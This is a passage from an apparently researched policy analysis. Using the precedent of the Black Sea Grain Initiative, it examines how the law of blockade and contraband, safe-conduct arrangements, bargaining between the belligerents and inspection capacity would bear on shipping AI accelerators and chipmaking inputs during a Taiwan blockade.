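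Raina calls the American position isolated. The San Remo Manual rejected a rule that would have made merchant ships targets if they were part of the enemy's war-sustaining effort. Its drafters reviewed the two world wars, the Iran–Iraq war and the Falklands War, and concluded that no such rule existed. They also thought that adopting one would weaken the protection of civilian property. This is a serious objection, because almost any export brings a government some revenue, so the American argument has no obvious limit.

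The dispute over the war-sustaining argument has continued during the war in Ukraine. Ukraine has attacked tankers to reduce Russia's oil revenue, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Ukrainian Attacks Against Gambian-Flagged Oil Tankers in the Black Sea*. The Newport Manual's second edition concludes that the Nord Stream gas pipelines were lawful targets if Ukraine was responsible for the 2022 attacks on them. Raina reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the war-sustaining argument in a criminal case about the same sabotage.

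Chips and servers are Taiwan's largest exports, so China could use the American argument to justify attacks on cargo flights, airports or chip factories. An agreement would need an explicit promise not to attack them, even though outbound chips are not contraband.

### Four shipments

Suppose first that a neutral airline flies accelerators out of a blockaded Taiwan. The blockading state could intercept the aircraft, order it to land at one of its own airfields and capture it for breaching the blockade. But the San Remo Manual does not list breach of blockade as a reason to attack a neutral aircraft, although it permits attacks on neutral ships that breach a blockade and refuse to stop. It allows the blockading state to capture goods on a neutral aircraft only if they are contraband, so the state might have to release the accelerators even if it kept the plane.

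Few airlines would rely on this. Older law let a captor keep a blockade-runner's cargo as well, and the accelerators would lose value for months while a court considered the case. An agreement would have to lift the blockade for these flights, and the blockading state would have to notify other governments of the change.

The airline's nationality is important because a neutral flag has protected enemy goods other than contraband since the Paris Declaration of 1856, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area* explains. Taiwan's own airlines would not have this protection, so China could capture their aircraft and the cargo on board anywhere outside neutral airspace, without searching them first.

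Helium going into Taiwan would have a weaker legal position. A blockade would stop helium shipments whatever their purpose. Without a blockade, a belligerent could list helium as contraband and easily point to a military use, since it is used to pressurise rocket fuel tanks. Hospitals need helium for MRI scanners, but suppliers ship it in the same bulk containers that serve factories, so the medical exemption would be hard to apply.

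The older law gave more protection to goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the London Declaration of 1909, which never came into force but still influences the rules, a belligerent could seize such goods only if they were going to the enemy's armed forces or government. Raina reports that both manuals treat this restriction as obsolete because of what states did in the two world wars. He is less sure, since lawyers still disputed the point after 1945. If the restriction survives, helium bound for a private chipmaker should normally be safe from seizure.

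Accelerators bound for a belligerent's data centres are the easiest of these cargoes to classify as contraband. They can run military software, and the American list for Iran includes information technology equipment. Sending them through a neutral airport would not protect them from seizure, because the rule of continuous voyage lets a belligerent seize contraband on an earlier leg if its final destination is enemy territory.

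If the United States joined a war over Taiwan, accelerators flying from Taiwan to Texas would be heading for territory controlled by one of China's enemies, and under this rule China could claim the right to seize them without a blockade. It could make the same claim about accelerators shipped to the United States from a neutral country. Deliveries to an American company's data centre in a neutral Gulf state should be safer, because the San Remo definition depends on who controls the territory, not who owns the building.

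A lithography machine is harder to classify. No army fights with one, but a factory can use it to make chips for weapons. The American list would cover it as manufacturing equipment if the circumstances suggested a military use. Under the London Declaration, showing that an import freed other resources for the army would not be enough to make it contraband. The San Remo Manual gives the belligerent more discretion, because its test is only whether the goods "may be susceptible for use in armed conflict".

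A broken part sent from Taiwan to the Netherlands for repair would not be contraband, but the repaired part could be contraband on its way back. An agreement that covered only exports from Taiwan would not protect the return trip, and the machine would stay out of action without the part.

### Calling it a quarantine

A state might prefer to present its restrictions as customs or police work rather than declare a blockade. Such a quarantine has a weaker legal basis on the high seas. In peacetime, a ship there is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and Asia Times notes that warships may board foreign vessels only in narrow cases, such as suspected piracy, slave trading or false flagging. A state relying on peacetime law could not seize foreign ships' cargo there as contraband.

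A quarantine would also free the state from the San Remo rules on advance notice, equal treatment of all flags and passage for food and medicine, which apply to blockades. Customs officers can treat buyers differently, and they control exports as well as imports. China, which claims Taiwan's ports as its own, could demand a licence for every accelerator and grant licences only to countries it favoured. Other governments would reject its authority, but a shipper might still apply for a licence.

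The distinction between policing and belligerent action could become unclear as soon as someone fired a shot. According to Kraska, the Newport Manual's second edition holds that even minimal armed force by one state against another creates an international armed conflict. It leaves open whether the rules on capture and neutral trade then apply in full. A ship's captain might not know whether a patrol boat was acting as police or as a belligerent. An agreement could avoid this problem by specifying what inspectors may do and leaving the source of their authority unresolved.

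### The legal basis of the grain agreement

The UN text of the grain agreement avoided the question by citing two rules on ship security and not mentioning a war, a blockade or contraband. The rules are Regulation XI-2/11 of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and paragraph 4.26 in Part B of the ISPS Code, a set of security measures for ships and ports that governments adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

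The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 725/2004* (2004) reproduces both Regulation XI-2/11 and paragraph 4.26. Regulation XI-2/11 lets governments agree on alternative security arrangements for short international voyages on fixed routes between their ports, and the EU wanted its members to use it for scheduled short-distance shipping. Under paragraph 4.26, ships from other countries may use the route only if their flag state agrees to the arrangements and requires its ships to comply. Ships on the route may not exchange cargo or have other dealings with ships outside the arrangement, a restriction that suited the Black Sea Grain Initiative's aim of keeping weapons out.

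The grain ships only partly fit these rules. Odesa to Istanbul is a short voyage between two of the parties, Ukraine and Türkiye, but Russia had no port on the route, and many cargoes continued to Spain or China. The rules were probably attractive because they let Russia and Ukraine cooperate on a technical matter without accepting each other's claims about the war.

The rules of the International Ship and Port Facility Security (ISPS) Code did not protect anyone from attack. The Code deals with prevention, and its preamble excludes the response to an attack. Russia's promise not to fire on the ships came from the Black Sea Grain Initiative.

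Just Security's *The Law of Treaties in Wartime* argues that this promise was legally binding. The separate copies were mirror agreements, meaning that Russia and Ukraine signed identical texts with Türkiye and the UN Secretary-General but not with each other. The text refers to "Parties" who "agree" and uses "shall", as treaties normally do. Russia's memorandum with the UN on its own exports, by contrast, states that it is not a treaty.

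The agreement had no clause on suspension or disputes. When Russia suspended its participation in October 2022, a Turkish official objected that Russia had not notified Türkiye. Guterres and Erdoğan had no court or arbitrator to turn to, so they had to persuade Putin to return, and the treaty may have given them a useful argument.

An agreement on AI hardware could not easily use the same legal basis. The SOLAS security rules apply to ships and port facilities, so they would not cover a cargo flight. They might suit a short sea route carrying wafers or chemicals from Japan, but Taiwan is not a party to SOLAS. Without this basis, the negotiators would lose some convenient neutral wording but no protection from attack, which they would have to write into the agreement in any case.

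### What the law offers cargo aircraft

Air freight has no close equivalent to the SOLAS rule. The main treaty on civil aviation, the Chicago Convention of 1944, leaves states free to act as belligerents or neutrals in wartime. The San Remo Manual is more helpful because it covers civil aircraft as well as ships.

A belligerent's military aircraft may intercept a neutral cargo plane if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the plane is subject to capture. Nobody can search a plane in flight, so the pilot must land at one of the belligerent's airfields that is safe and reasonably accessible. To avoid this, belligerents may inspect the cargo in advance and certify that it contains no contraband. Neutral governments may also run their own certification schemes. Accepting one side's inspection is not a hostile act against the other. These provisions would allow inspectors to check accelerators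 at the departure airport, much as the Joint Coordination Centre's teams checked ships near Istanbul.

A neutral military aircraft can also take a neutral cargo plane under its control on a flight to a neutral airfield. The plane is then exempt from search if the escort's government guarantees that it carries no contraband. But the exemption does not cover breaching a blockade, so it would do little to help move accelerators off a blockaded island.

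Passenger airliners have stronger protection from attack than freighters. Airlines could carry server trays in the holds of passenger planes, but this would put travellers at risk to protect cargo, and the airliners would still be open to capture.

The best legal basis for an agreement is safe conduct. If the warring parties agree to let an aircraft pass, neither may attack or capture it, even if it belongs to the enemy. The aircraft must keep to its agreed role, accept inspection and change course when ordered. If it breaks these conditions, it may be attacked only if the breach is serious enough to make it a military target and there is no other way to divert or control it. Under the manual, the warring parties may also exempt particular goods from capture by "special arrangement". An agreement on AI hardware should use both provisions to protect the accelerators as well as the aircraft.

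Safe conduct works only if the forces along the route know about it. During the Second World War, an American submarine sank the *Awa Maru*, a Japanese ship that the United States had promised safe passage. The San Remo Manual recommends that governments and air traffic authorities keep military commanders continuously informed of each civil aircraft's route, destination and cargo.

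## What each side at war must gain from the deal

A state at war that may lawfully stop a shipment needs a reason to let it through. Ukraine signed the grain agreement because it had grain to sell and no cheap way to ship it. Russia's reasons are harder to explain, because the agreement helped its enemy earn money during the war. An agreement on AI hardware would have to give the blockading state reasons at least as good as Russia's.

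### What Ukraine and Russia gained

Ukraine earned money from grain that had been stuck in its silos, and emptied them just as farmers needed the space for the 2022 harvest. It gave up little control over its coast in return. Under the UN text, Ukraine kept authority over all activities in its territorial waters. Inspectors boarded the ships in Turkish harbours, so no Russian officials entered Ukrainian ports.

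Ukraine also kept most of the mines that protected Odesa. Two weeks before the signing, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would let the grain out if Ukraine cleared the mines. The final text called for a minesweeper only if one was needed, and the minesweeper had to come from another country that all the parties accepted.

Russia's most concrete gain was the inspection of ships bound for Ukraine, which it feared would carry weapons. The inspectors' main job was to look for unauthorised cargo and people on ships travelling in either direction. Without an agreement, Russian warships would have had to stop neutral ships at sea, partly within range of Ukrainian missiles. In Istanbul, Russian inspectors could do the same work safely and with the shipowners' consent.

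Russia also improved its standing with food-importing countries, several of which had pressed it to sign. It gave up little military freedom, since the promise not to attack covered only the ships and port facilities taking part. Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa the day after the signing. Russia first told Türkiye it had nothing to do with the strike, then announced it had destroyed a warship and a store of anti-ship missiles.

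### The UN's promise to Russia

Russia also wanted help with its own exports. The United Nations' *Memorandum of Understanding between the Russian Federation and the Secretariat*, signed on the same day as the grain agreement, covers Russian food and fertiliser, including ammonia, a raw material for fertiliser. Russia promised to keep up its commercial supplies, to tell the UN about obstacles to them, and to facilitate food and fertiliser exports from Ukrainian-controlled ports. The UN promised to work on obstacles in finance, insurance and shipping, and to "endeavor" to persuade governments and companies to exempt Russian food and fertiliser from sanctions in practice.

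The words "in practice" matter because Western governments maintained that their sanctions did not apply to food and fertiliser. The US Treasury had published guidance saying so a week earlier. But banks, insurers and shipping companies were wary of any business with Russia, and the UN could only try to reassure them. It had not imposed the sanctions and could not lift them, and the governments that could had not signed the memorandum.

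Russia described the promise more generously. According to the state news agency TASS, the UN's work was supposed to relax and lift the sanctions that hindered Russian farm exports. By March 2023 Russia had turned this reading into five demands:

- reconnect Rosselkhozbank, the state agricultural bank, to the SWIFT payments system;
- allow deliveries of farm machinery and spare parts to Russia;
- lift restrictions on insurance and on access to foreign ports;
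- reopen a pipeline that carried Russian ammonia to the Ukrainian port of Pivdennyi;
- unfreeze the foreign assets of Russian food and fertiliser companies.

Western governments or companies would have had to meet four of these demands. Ukraine partly controlled only the pipeline. The grain agreement listed ammonia among the goods that could leave the three ports, but it did not oblige Ukraine to let Russian ammonia cross its territory. In September 2022, Zelenskyy offered to allow this if Russia released Ukrainian prisoners of war, but Russia refused. In a letter that the United Nations (2023) circulated, Russia complained that the blocked ammonia could have helped produce food for 45 million people, mainly in Africa.

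Russia gave these unmet demands as its reason for leaving the grain agreement in July 2023, but the memorandum continued for its full three-year term. UNCTAD's *Memorandum of Understanding with the Russian Federation* (2025) records a last round of consultations in Geneva on 11 July 2025. A week earlier, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN complained of "only limited progress", according to NAMPA's *Russia-UN Memorandum Fails to Deliver Systemic Solutions for Farmers* (2025). Russia's record grain exports in 2022/23 suggest that the obstacles harmed its grain trade less than it claimed, although its ammonia exports through Ukraine never resumed.

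The UN's memorandum with Russia helped persuade Russia to sign, but it left Russia with a grievance that Ukraine could not settle. If China demanded a change in US export controls in return for letting accelerators leave Taiwan, a UN promise to lobby Washington would create the same problem, so the United States would have to make the commitment itself.

### Had force already opened the route?

A more sceptical explanation for Russia's signature is that it was giving up something it had already partly lost. Ukrainian missiles sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in April 2022. At the end of June, after weeks of Ukrainian attacks, Russian troops left Snake Island, a small outpost near the mouth of the Danube that overlooks the sea lanes to Odesa. Russia called the withdrawal a gesture of goodwill, and its defence ministry presented it as proof that Russia was not blockading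 Ukraine's economy. Russia signed the deal about three weeks later.

Some trade resumed without an agreement. In July, once Russian forces had left the island, cargo ships began to enter the Danube through its Bystre mouth, on the Ukrainian side of the delta. Russia's weaker position near the coast also made a landing at Odesa less likely, so Ukraine could more safely guide ships through its mines. After the agreement ended, Ukraine opened its own coastal route without Russia's consent.

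But the three large ports stayed closed until the agreement took effect. Russia could still hit them with missiles, as it showed on 23 July, and few shipowners would have sailed there in the summer of 2022 without a Russian promise to hold fire. The diplomacy was also well under way before Russia left Snake Island, since Guterres had set up his two teams on 10 May. Ukraine's military success probably reduced what Russia could demand in return for safe passage, but did not yet remove the need for Russian consent.

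The same would be true of an airlift from Taiwan. If China could close the island's airspace at little risk to itself, it could ask for a great deal to open it. But if it were losing aircraft and ships in the attempt, it might see a few approved flights a day as a small concession.

### How enemies signed without signing together

Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelenskyy, said Ukraine would not sign any document with Russia, which was invading it. The two governments instead signed mirror agreements with respected third parties. Each government could then tell its public that it had made promises to those parties and none to its enemy.

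The separation was partly presentational. The copy Ukraine signed names Russia as a party and commits all parties not to attack the ships. Ukraine sent its infrastructure minister to sign, which fit its view of the agreement as port business, while Russia and Türkiye sent their defence ministers. In the Istanbul office, the Ukrainian and Russian delegations worked apart and were to meet only in an emergency.

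Mirror agreements would appeal to China and Taiwan even more, because China does not recognise Taiwan's government. They would solve only part of the problem, because China also objects when other governments sign official agreements with Taiwan.

The United States and China already use a looser method in their trade dispute. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of several measures against American companies, while Washington extended its suspension of restrictions on Chinese ones. Officials had spoken by video three days before, but each government changed its own rules by its own notice. China could open an air route in the same way by announcing that it would not stop certain flights, and the other governments could separately announce what they would do in return. Nobody would have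 to sign anything with Taiwan, but any government could withdraw its notice overnight.

### Why Türkiye could hold it together

Türkiye served as the guarantor state, a third state whose territory, forces or standing both sides rely on to run an arrangement. It filled this role in large part because of its geography. A ship sailing from Odesa to the Mediterranean has to pass through the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles, two straits in Turkish territory, so inspectors could meet every ship without going to Ukraine or working on the open sea.

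The 1936 Montreux Convention governs traffic through the Turkish straits. It lets all countries' merchant ships pass, but when Türkiye is neutral in a war, it must close the straits to the warring states' warships unless they are returning to their home bases. Türkiye applied this rule at the end of February 2022, so Russia could not replace the *Moskva* with a ship from another fleet. Türkiye also asked other countries to keep their warships out, which spared Russia a larger NATO presence in the Black Sea. Both Ukraine and Russia therefore had an advantage to lose if Türkiye became less strict.

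The convention provides only for a sanitary check, so it did not give Türkiye the power to search merchant ships for weapons. The inspections needed the consent of both sides, which they gave in the grain agreement. The agreement let Türkiye choose the harbours.

Türkiye had working relations with both governments. It belongs to NATO, had sold Ukraine armed drones and rejected Russia's annexation of Crimea. But it had not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, it bought Russian gas, and a Russian state company was building Türkiye's first nuclear power station. It had hosted Russian and Ukrainian negotiators in March 2022. Military delegations from the three countries met UN officials in Istanbul on 13 July, and Erdoğan discussed the grain plan with Putin in Tehran six days later. As a large buyer of grain, Türkiye also had reason to want the agreement to last.

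### The conditions applied to AI hardware

Several circumstances made the grain bargain possible, and accelerators share only some of them.

| Condition | Grain from Ukraine | Accelerators from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side can reopen the route alone | True in July 2022 | Probably true, unless outside forces break the blockade |
| The blockading state gains something it values | Inspection, goodwill and a promise of help with exports | Depends mainly on what the United States offers |
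| Countries it wants to please ask for passage | African and other importing countries did | The largest buyers are American companies |
| The cargo does little to help the enemy fight | It earned money but had no direct military use | It earns money and can run military software |
| A third state can host the inspections | Türkiye | No state has the same position on the route |

The first condition is the easiest to meet, and the middle three are the hardest. Whether a guarantor can be found depends on the details of a Taiwan crisis. Russia let grain through because stopping it had become embarrassing and brought few military benefits. But a state blockading Taiwan might stop AI accelerators because its enemy needs them.

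### Why a blockading state might want to stop them

The United States already considers it worthwhile to deny accelerators to rivals in peacetime. On 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department announced new limits on sales to foreign data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced AI models on American chips. China could apply the same reasoning to American companies. Nvidia's recent sales would equal about 1.5 million accelerators a quarter if it sold only GB300 racks, which hold 72 each. A three-month blockade would keep a large share of those accelerators from China's main competitor.

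China, as the blockading state, would also benefit from delay. Wheat shipped two months late still feeds people, but an accelerator loses value quickly, and a company that receives it late may have fallen behind its rivals. Slow inspections would therefore serve China almost as well as refusing passage, which is a reason to doubt any agreement that does not set a time limit for them.

Accelerators also lack grain's humanitarian appeal. People need a constant supply of grain, whereas an accelerator lasts for years. If deliveries stopped, existing data centres would keep running, so hospitals and businesses that depend on AI would not lose it at once. The main loss would be growth in computing power. Governments would complain, but a president would be unlikely to fly to Beijing to plead for accelerators as Macky Sall went to Russia to plead for grain.

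Some countries that China wants to please would still have an interest in the shipments. The Gulf states want accelerators for their data centres, and without the shipments South Korea and Japan would lose a customer for their memory and materials. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia also host data centres, but the November rule requires new licences to sell advanced AI chips to them, as well as to Singapore and Brazil. Their governments may be less willing to use their influence with China to obtain chips that the United States might not let them buy.

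### Whether China needs the chips too

The opposite argument is that both sides would lose from a complete stoppage, so both would have a reason to prevent it. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a peacetime version of the commercial case in April 2026, when he argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If Chinese companies relied on Nvidia and Nvidia relied on their money, China would hurt its own companies by cutting off Taiwan.

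Events in 2026 give this argument little support in the case of accelerators. In January the United States made it possible to sell China the H200, an older Hopper-generation Nvidia accelerator. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China itself was holding back imports. When it finally let ByteDance and Tencent take delivery, it required them to keep most of the U.S.-licensed chips outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By then Chinese chipmakers had taken much of the market.

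Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). These sales were about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that the decision puts the two governments' licensing arrangement in doubt. Neither Nvidia nor China now depends much on this trade.

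ByteDance and Tencent wanted the chips, so low sales do not prove that Chinese companies have no use for them. Beijing may have restricted imports to give its own chipmakers customers while they catch up. A government following that policy might accept a wartime shortage of foreign accelerators in order to become self-sufficient. China's dependence on less advanced Taiwanese chips is a better basis for a bargain. Chinese factories put them in phones, cars and other goods, many for export, and a blockade would interrupt the supply of these chips too.

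### What the two sides could trade

Any trade would start from the controls that the United States and China already have on each other. In early December 2026 the main ones were:

| Measure | Imposed by | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to China of H200-class accelerators | United States | Officials decide case by case |
| Sales to China of more advanced accelerators | United States | Officials normally refuse |
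| Sales to Chinese companies' data centres abroad | United States | Licence required; tighter rules since 19 November |
| Controls on companies half-owned by listed firms | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Wider rare earth controls of October 2025 | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
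| Ban on dual-use goods for the US military | China | In force |

The most obvious American concession would be to let China buy more accelerators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the current terms. The Bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control office, will consider sales of chips below set limits on processing performance and memory speed. The seller must show that the sales will not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and China and Macau together may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers have received.

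These terms apply only to exports from the United States. The Bureau will normally refuse permission to send the same chips directly from Taiwan to China. Under the present rule, an H200 made in Taiwan would have to be flown to the United States for testing before it could go to China. The United States would have to change the rule before China could collect its share at a Taiwanese airport.

Negotiators could still use the limit of one chip for China to every two for American customers. China might let two accelerators leave for the United States for each one it received. Each side would have a reason to keep the flow going, and neither would have to trust the other to keep a promise later. But the exchange would be uneven, because China could stop the flights at any time, while the United States could not take back chips it had already delivered. Small, frequent deliveries would limit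 what the United States could lose.

Access to computing outside China might interest Beijing more than the H200. Exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded them in guidance of 31 May. The November rule, which took effect on 19 November according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), added checks on who owns and controls the customers of foreign data centres. Washington could relax these rules and later restore them, since a data centre in a neutral country can cut off a customer. But relaxing them would let an adversary train AI models during a war, which the November rule is meant to prevent.

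China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium and refines most of its rare earths. Manufacturers use gallium in power electronics and optical links, germanium in fibre-optic cable, and rare earths in the magnets of precision machines. China would be both the seller of these minerals and the state blocking the route, so selling them would not compensate it for allowing passage. Including them in the deal would add to what China offers and let it ask for more in return.

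China has shown that it can use these controls as a bargaining tool without lifting them permanently. It restricted certain rare earths in April 2025 and widened the restrictions in October. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China paused the wider restrictions in November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) describes a similar pause for gallium, germanium and antimony. China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China therefore already distinguishes, at least on paper, between civilian and military buyers, as an agreement on accelerators would also need to do.

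The American measure most like these pauses is the suspension of the 50% Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to companies at least half owned by restricted firms. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. The first pauses lasted a year and the latest about two months, much as Russia went from 120-day extensions to 60-day ones. The reason may be more benign here, since the two governments are negotiating a longer trade deal. But Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

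A war over Taiwan would probably end these suspensions within days. Negotiators might then offer to restore them, which would be easier to defend at home than a new concession. A trade in ordinary chips would be easier still. China could allow flights carrying accelerators to American and other buyers, and in return Taiwan could keep supplying Chinese factories with the less advanced chips they bought before the war. Neither side would receive anything new. China would have to value those chips more than the damage it could do by withholding accelerators, and nobody outside its government can be sure that it would.

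### The case for leaving AI hardware out

Many supporters of export controls would reject such a trade. According to Technopolis News, China hawks in Washington opposed the H200 sales because they wanted to deprive Chinese AI companies of computing power and preserve the American lead. Johnson links the November rule to growing concern about the use of AI in hacking and in the design of biological weapons. These arguments concern peacetime sales, but they become stronger in a war, when the chips might help an enemy's armed forces within months. On this view, the United States should accept losing Taiwanese accelerators rather than supply China to get them back.

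The argument is weaker against a trade that gives China no accelerators. It also assumes the United States could bear the loss better than China could, which is doubtful while American companies buy most of their accelerators from Taiwan and Chinese companies increasingly buy at home.

A separate objection is that a deal could weaken deterrence. Taiwan's importance to the chip industry may discourage an attack, an idea often called the "silicon shield". If governments agreed in advance to keep chips moving through a blockade, they would reduce the damage it does to the world economy, and so weaken one of China's reasons not to try one. The effect would depend on how much the prospect of losing chips deters China, compared with the prospect of fighting the United States. Governments could limit the risk by preparing the technical details privately and making no public offer before a war.

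Accelerators could also delay more urgent cargo. Under a blockade, Taiwan would need food, medicine and fuel, and at least some of these have a legal claim to passage. If negotiators put accelerators in the same agreement, China could hold up the whole agreement until it got the concessions it wanted for the chips. A separate agreement for AI hardware would reduce this danger but not remove it. The UN wrote separate documents for Ukraine's grain and Russia's exports, with different terms and no clause making one depend on the other, but Russia still treated them as a single package.

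## Writing the cargo list and inspecting the cargo

Once two enemies agree to let some goods through, someone has to list the goods and check that nothing else travels with them. The grain agreement had a short list, and the JCC in Istanbul did the checking. Inspection made the agreement acceptable to Russia, but it also gave any party an easy way to slow the traffic.

### One voyage

Under the *Procedures for Merchant Vessels* of the Joint Coordination Centre (JCC), a ship going to collect grain sent a form to the Ukrainian port authorities at least 44 hours before reaching Istanbul. The form listed the ship's owner, flag, last port, planned cargo and destination, and the name and nationality of each crew member. The Ukrainians had eight hours to pass the form to the JCC, where all the parties had to agree to register the ship.

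The ship anchored near Istanbul, and a team of Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN inspectors came aboard. The captain was supposed to have the hatches open and the crew list and tank records ready. The team confirmed that the holds were empty and that no unauthorised people were on board. It reported to the JCC, which told the captain whether to proceed.

The ship then sailed north along the agreed corridor, took on a Ukrainian pilot and loaded its grain. By noon each day, Ukraine sent the JCC a list of the ships due to leave the next day, and the JCC had to return the approved list by 4 p.m. The loaded ship sailed back to Istanbul for a second inspection, in which the team checked that it carried only grain, fertiliser or another food the JCC had authorised. The first such inspection, of the *Razoni* on 3 August 2022, took three hours, according to the JCC's *Inspection of first commercial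 vessel under the Black Sea Grain Initiative completed* (2022).

The JCC could refuse a ship for giving false information, carrying unauthorised goods or people, or failing to transmit its position by AIS, the radio system ships use to identify themselves. An inbound ship lost its clearance if it left the corridor, made an unauthorised stop or exchanged cargo with another ship.

The JCC applied these rules leniently. By mid-June 2023, ships had lost their AIS signals on more than 400 of 1,940 voyages and strayed from the corridor about 70 times, according to the United Nations (2023). The JCC contacted the captains and corrected them. AIS reception was poor in the war zone, and refusing every ship that lost its signal would have stopped about a fifth of the traffic.

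According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the inspectors did not check a ship's insurance or its compliance with safety treaties, and the JCC charged no fee.

### No cargo into Ukraine

The procedures call the agreement an "export only arrangement" and forbid ships from bringing any cargo into the three ports. This suited Russia, which feared weapons deliveries, and made the first inspection simple, because an empty hold is easy to recognise. Ukraine could accept the rule because it could still import goods by road, rail and the Danube.

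Taiwan has no land border, so the same rule would cut its chip factories off from imported supplies, including refilled helium containers and repaired machine parts.

An agreement on AI hardware would therefore need a second cargo list for incoming production inputs. Inspectors would have to look for forbidden goods among permitted ones, which is slower than confirming that a hold is empty.

### How much grain each inspection let through

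Each voyage needed two inspections, so *r* inspections a day allowed *r*/2 voyages. The average voyage carried about 33,000 tonnes, which gives a simple estimate:

monthly tonnage ≈ 30 × *r*/2 × 33,000 = 495,000 × *r*

One more inspection a day would have let ships carry about half a million more tonnes of cargo a month. The table compares this estimate with what the ships carried. The figures come from the UN's June update and its *Operational update from the Office of the UN Coordinator* (2023), published in July.

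| Month | Inspections a day | Estimate (million tonnes) | Actual (million tonnes) | Tonnes per ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 25,000 |
| September | 10.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 22,000 |
| October | 10.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 24,000 |
| November | 7.3 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 31,000 |
| December | 6.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 35,000 |
| January 2023 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 39,000 |
| February | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 41,000 |
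| March | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 45,000 |
| April | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 44,000 |
| May | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 40,000 |
| June | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 53,000 |

Over the eleven months, the estimate is 31.9 million tonnes and the actual total was 32.6 million. The match is close partly because 33,000 tonnes is the average for the same period. The estimate is less accurate for single months, mainly because ship sizes changed. A small ship needed the same two inspections as a large one, so exporters had good reason to send larger ships when inspections became scarce. In March 2023 they shipped 93 per cent of October's tonnage with about half as many inspections a day.

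The estimate also assumes that as many ships enter as leave. In September about 50 more ships left Ukraine than passed their second inspection, so a backlog of loaded ships was growing off Istanbul. In June 2023 the JCC was letting in few new ships, and 37 of its 59 inspections were of outbound ships.

Shippers of AI hardware would adapt in the same way if each flight needed an inspection. Flying trays without their cabinets, for example, would more than double the value of each planeload.

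### Who caused the delays

On 7 October 2022 about 120 ships were waiting for inspection, and loaded ships had been waiting nine days on average. The Joint Coordination Centre (2022) had already increased its inspection teams from two to four or five. It attributed the queue to growing demand and to ships that were not ready. More than 50 inspections had failed at the first attempt, and the Centre told captains to fix problems with fumigation, testing equipment and paperwork, among other things.

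The Joint Coordination Centre (2022) reported that by 24 October the queue included 97 loaded ships carrying 2.1 million tonnes, about half a month's exports. Lloyd's List's *Grain corridor requires 25 daily inspections to solve ship backlog* put the necessary rate at more than twice what the teams were managing. If ships were the same size as in September, 25 inspections a day would have let through about 8 million tonnes a month, almost double the corridor's best month. The JCC would therefore probably have needed that rate only until the queue cleared.

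A Ukrainian ministry accused Russian inspectors of dragging out their work from 14 October and counted more than 165 ships in the queue, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Ukraine calls on world to demand Russia stop artificial delays in inspections*. The monthly averages show no drop in October, but a drop in the second half of the month might not be visible in them.

Better evidence about the cause of the delays came when Russia suspended its participation at the end of October. On 1 November, UN and Turkish inspectors completed 36 inspections of outbound ships, more than three times October's daily average, according to the United Nations (2022). They may have used more teams or checked less carefully, and they had a long line of loaded ships to work through. Still, the faster pace suggests that unprepared ships did not cause most of the delay.

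Inspections slowed again after the November renewal. In the week to 23 November the JCC completed zero to six inspections a day, according to Reuters' *Russia denies slowing inspections for Ukraine grain ships* (2022). Ukraine's ambassador to Türkiye said that Russia was refusing to add teams or work faster, "probably with intent". His Russian counterpart, Aleksey Erkhov, replied that the agreement required three teams and that Russia was staffing one or two more as a favour. He added that inspections could go faster only if they became a formality. A UN spokeswoman mentioned bad weather, a change of staff and uncertainty about the renewal.

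Erkhov's figure of three teams does not appear in the agreement. The UN text sets staffing at an "agreed upon, required number of personnel", so any party could keep the number down by not agreeing to more. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Inspection challenges at Black Sea Grain Corridor* still described inspection resources as limited in December, when 91 ships were waiting.

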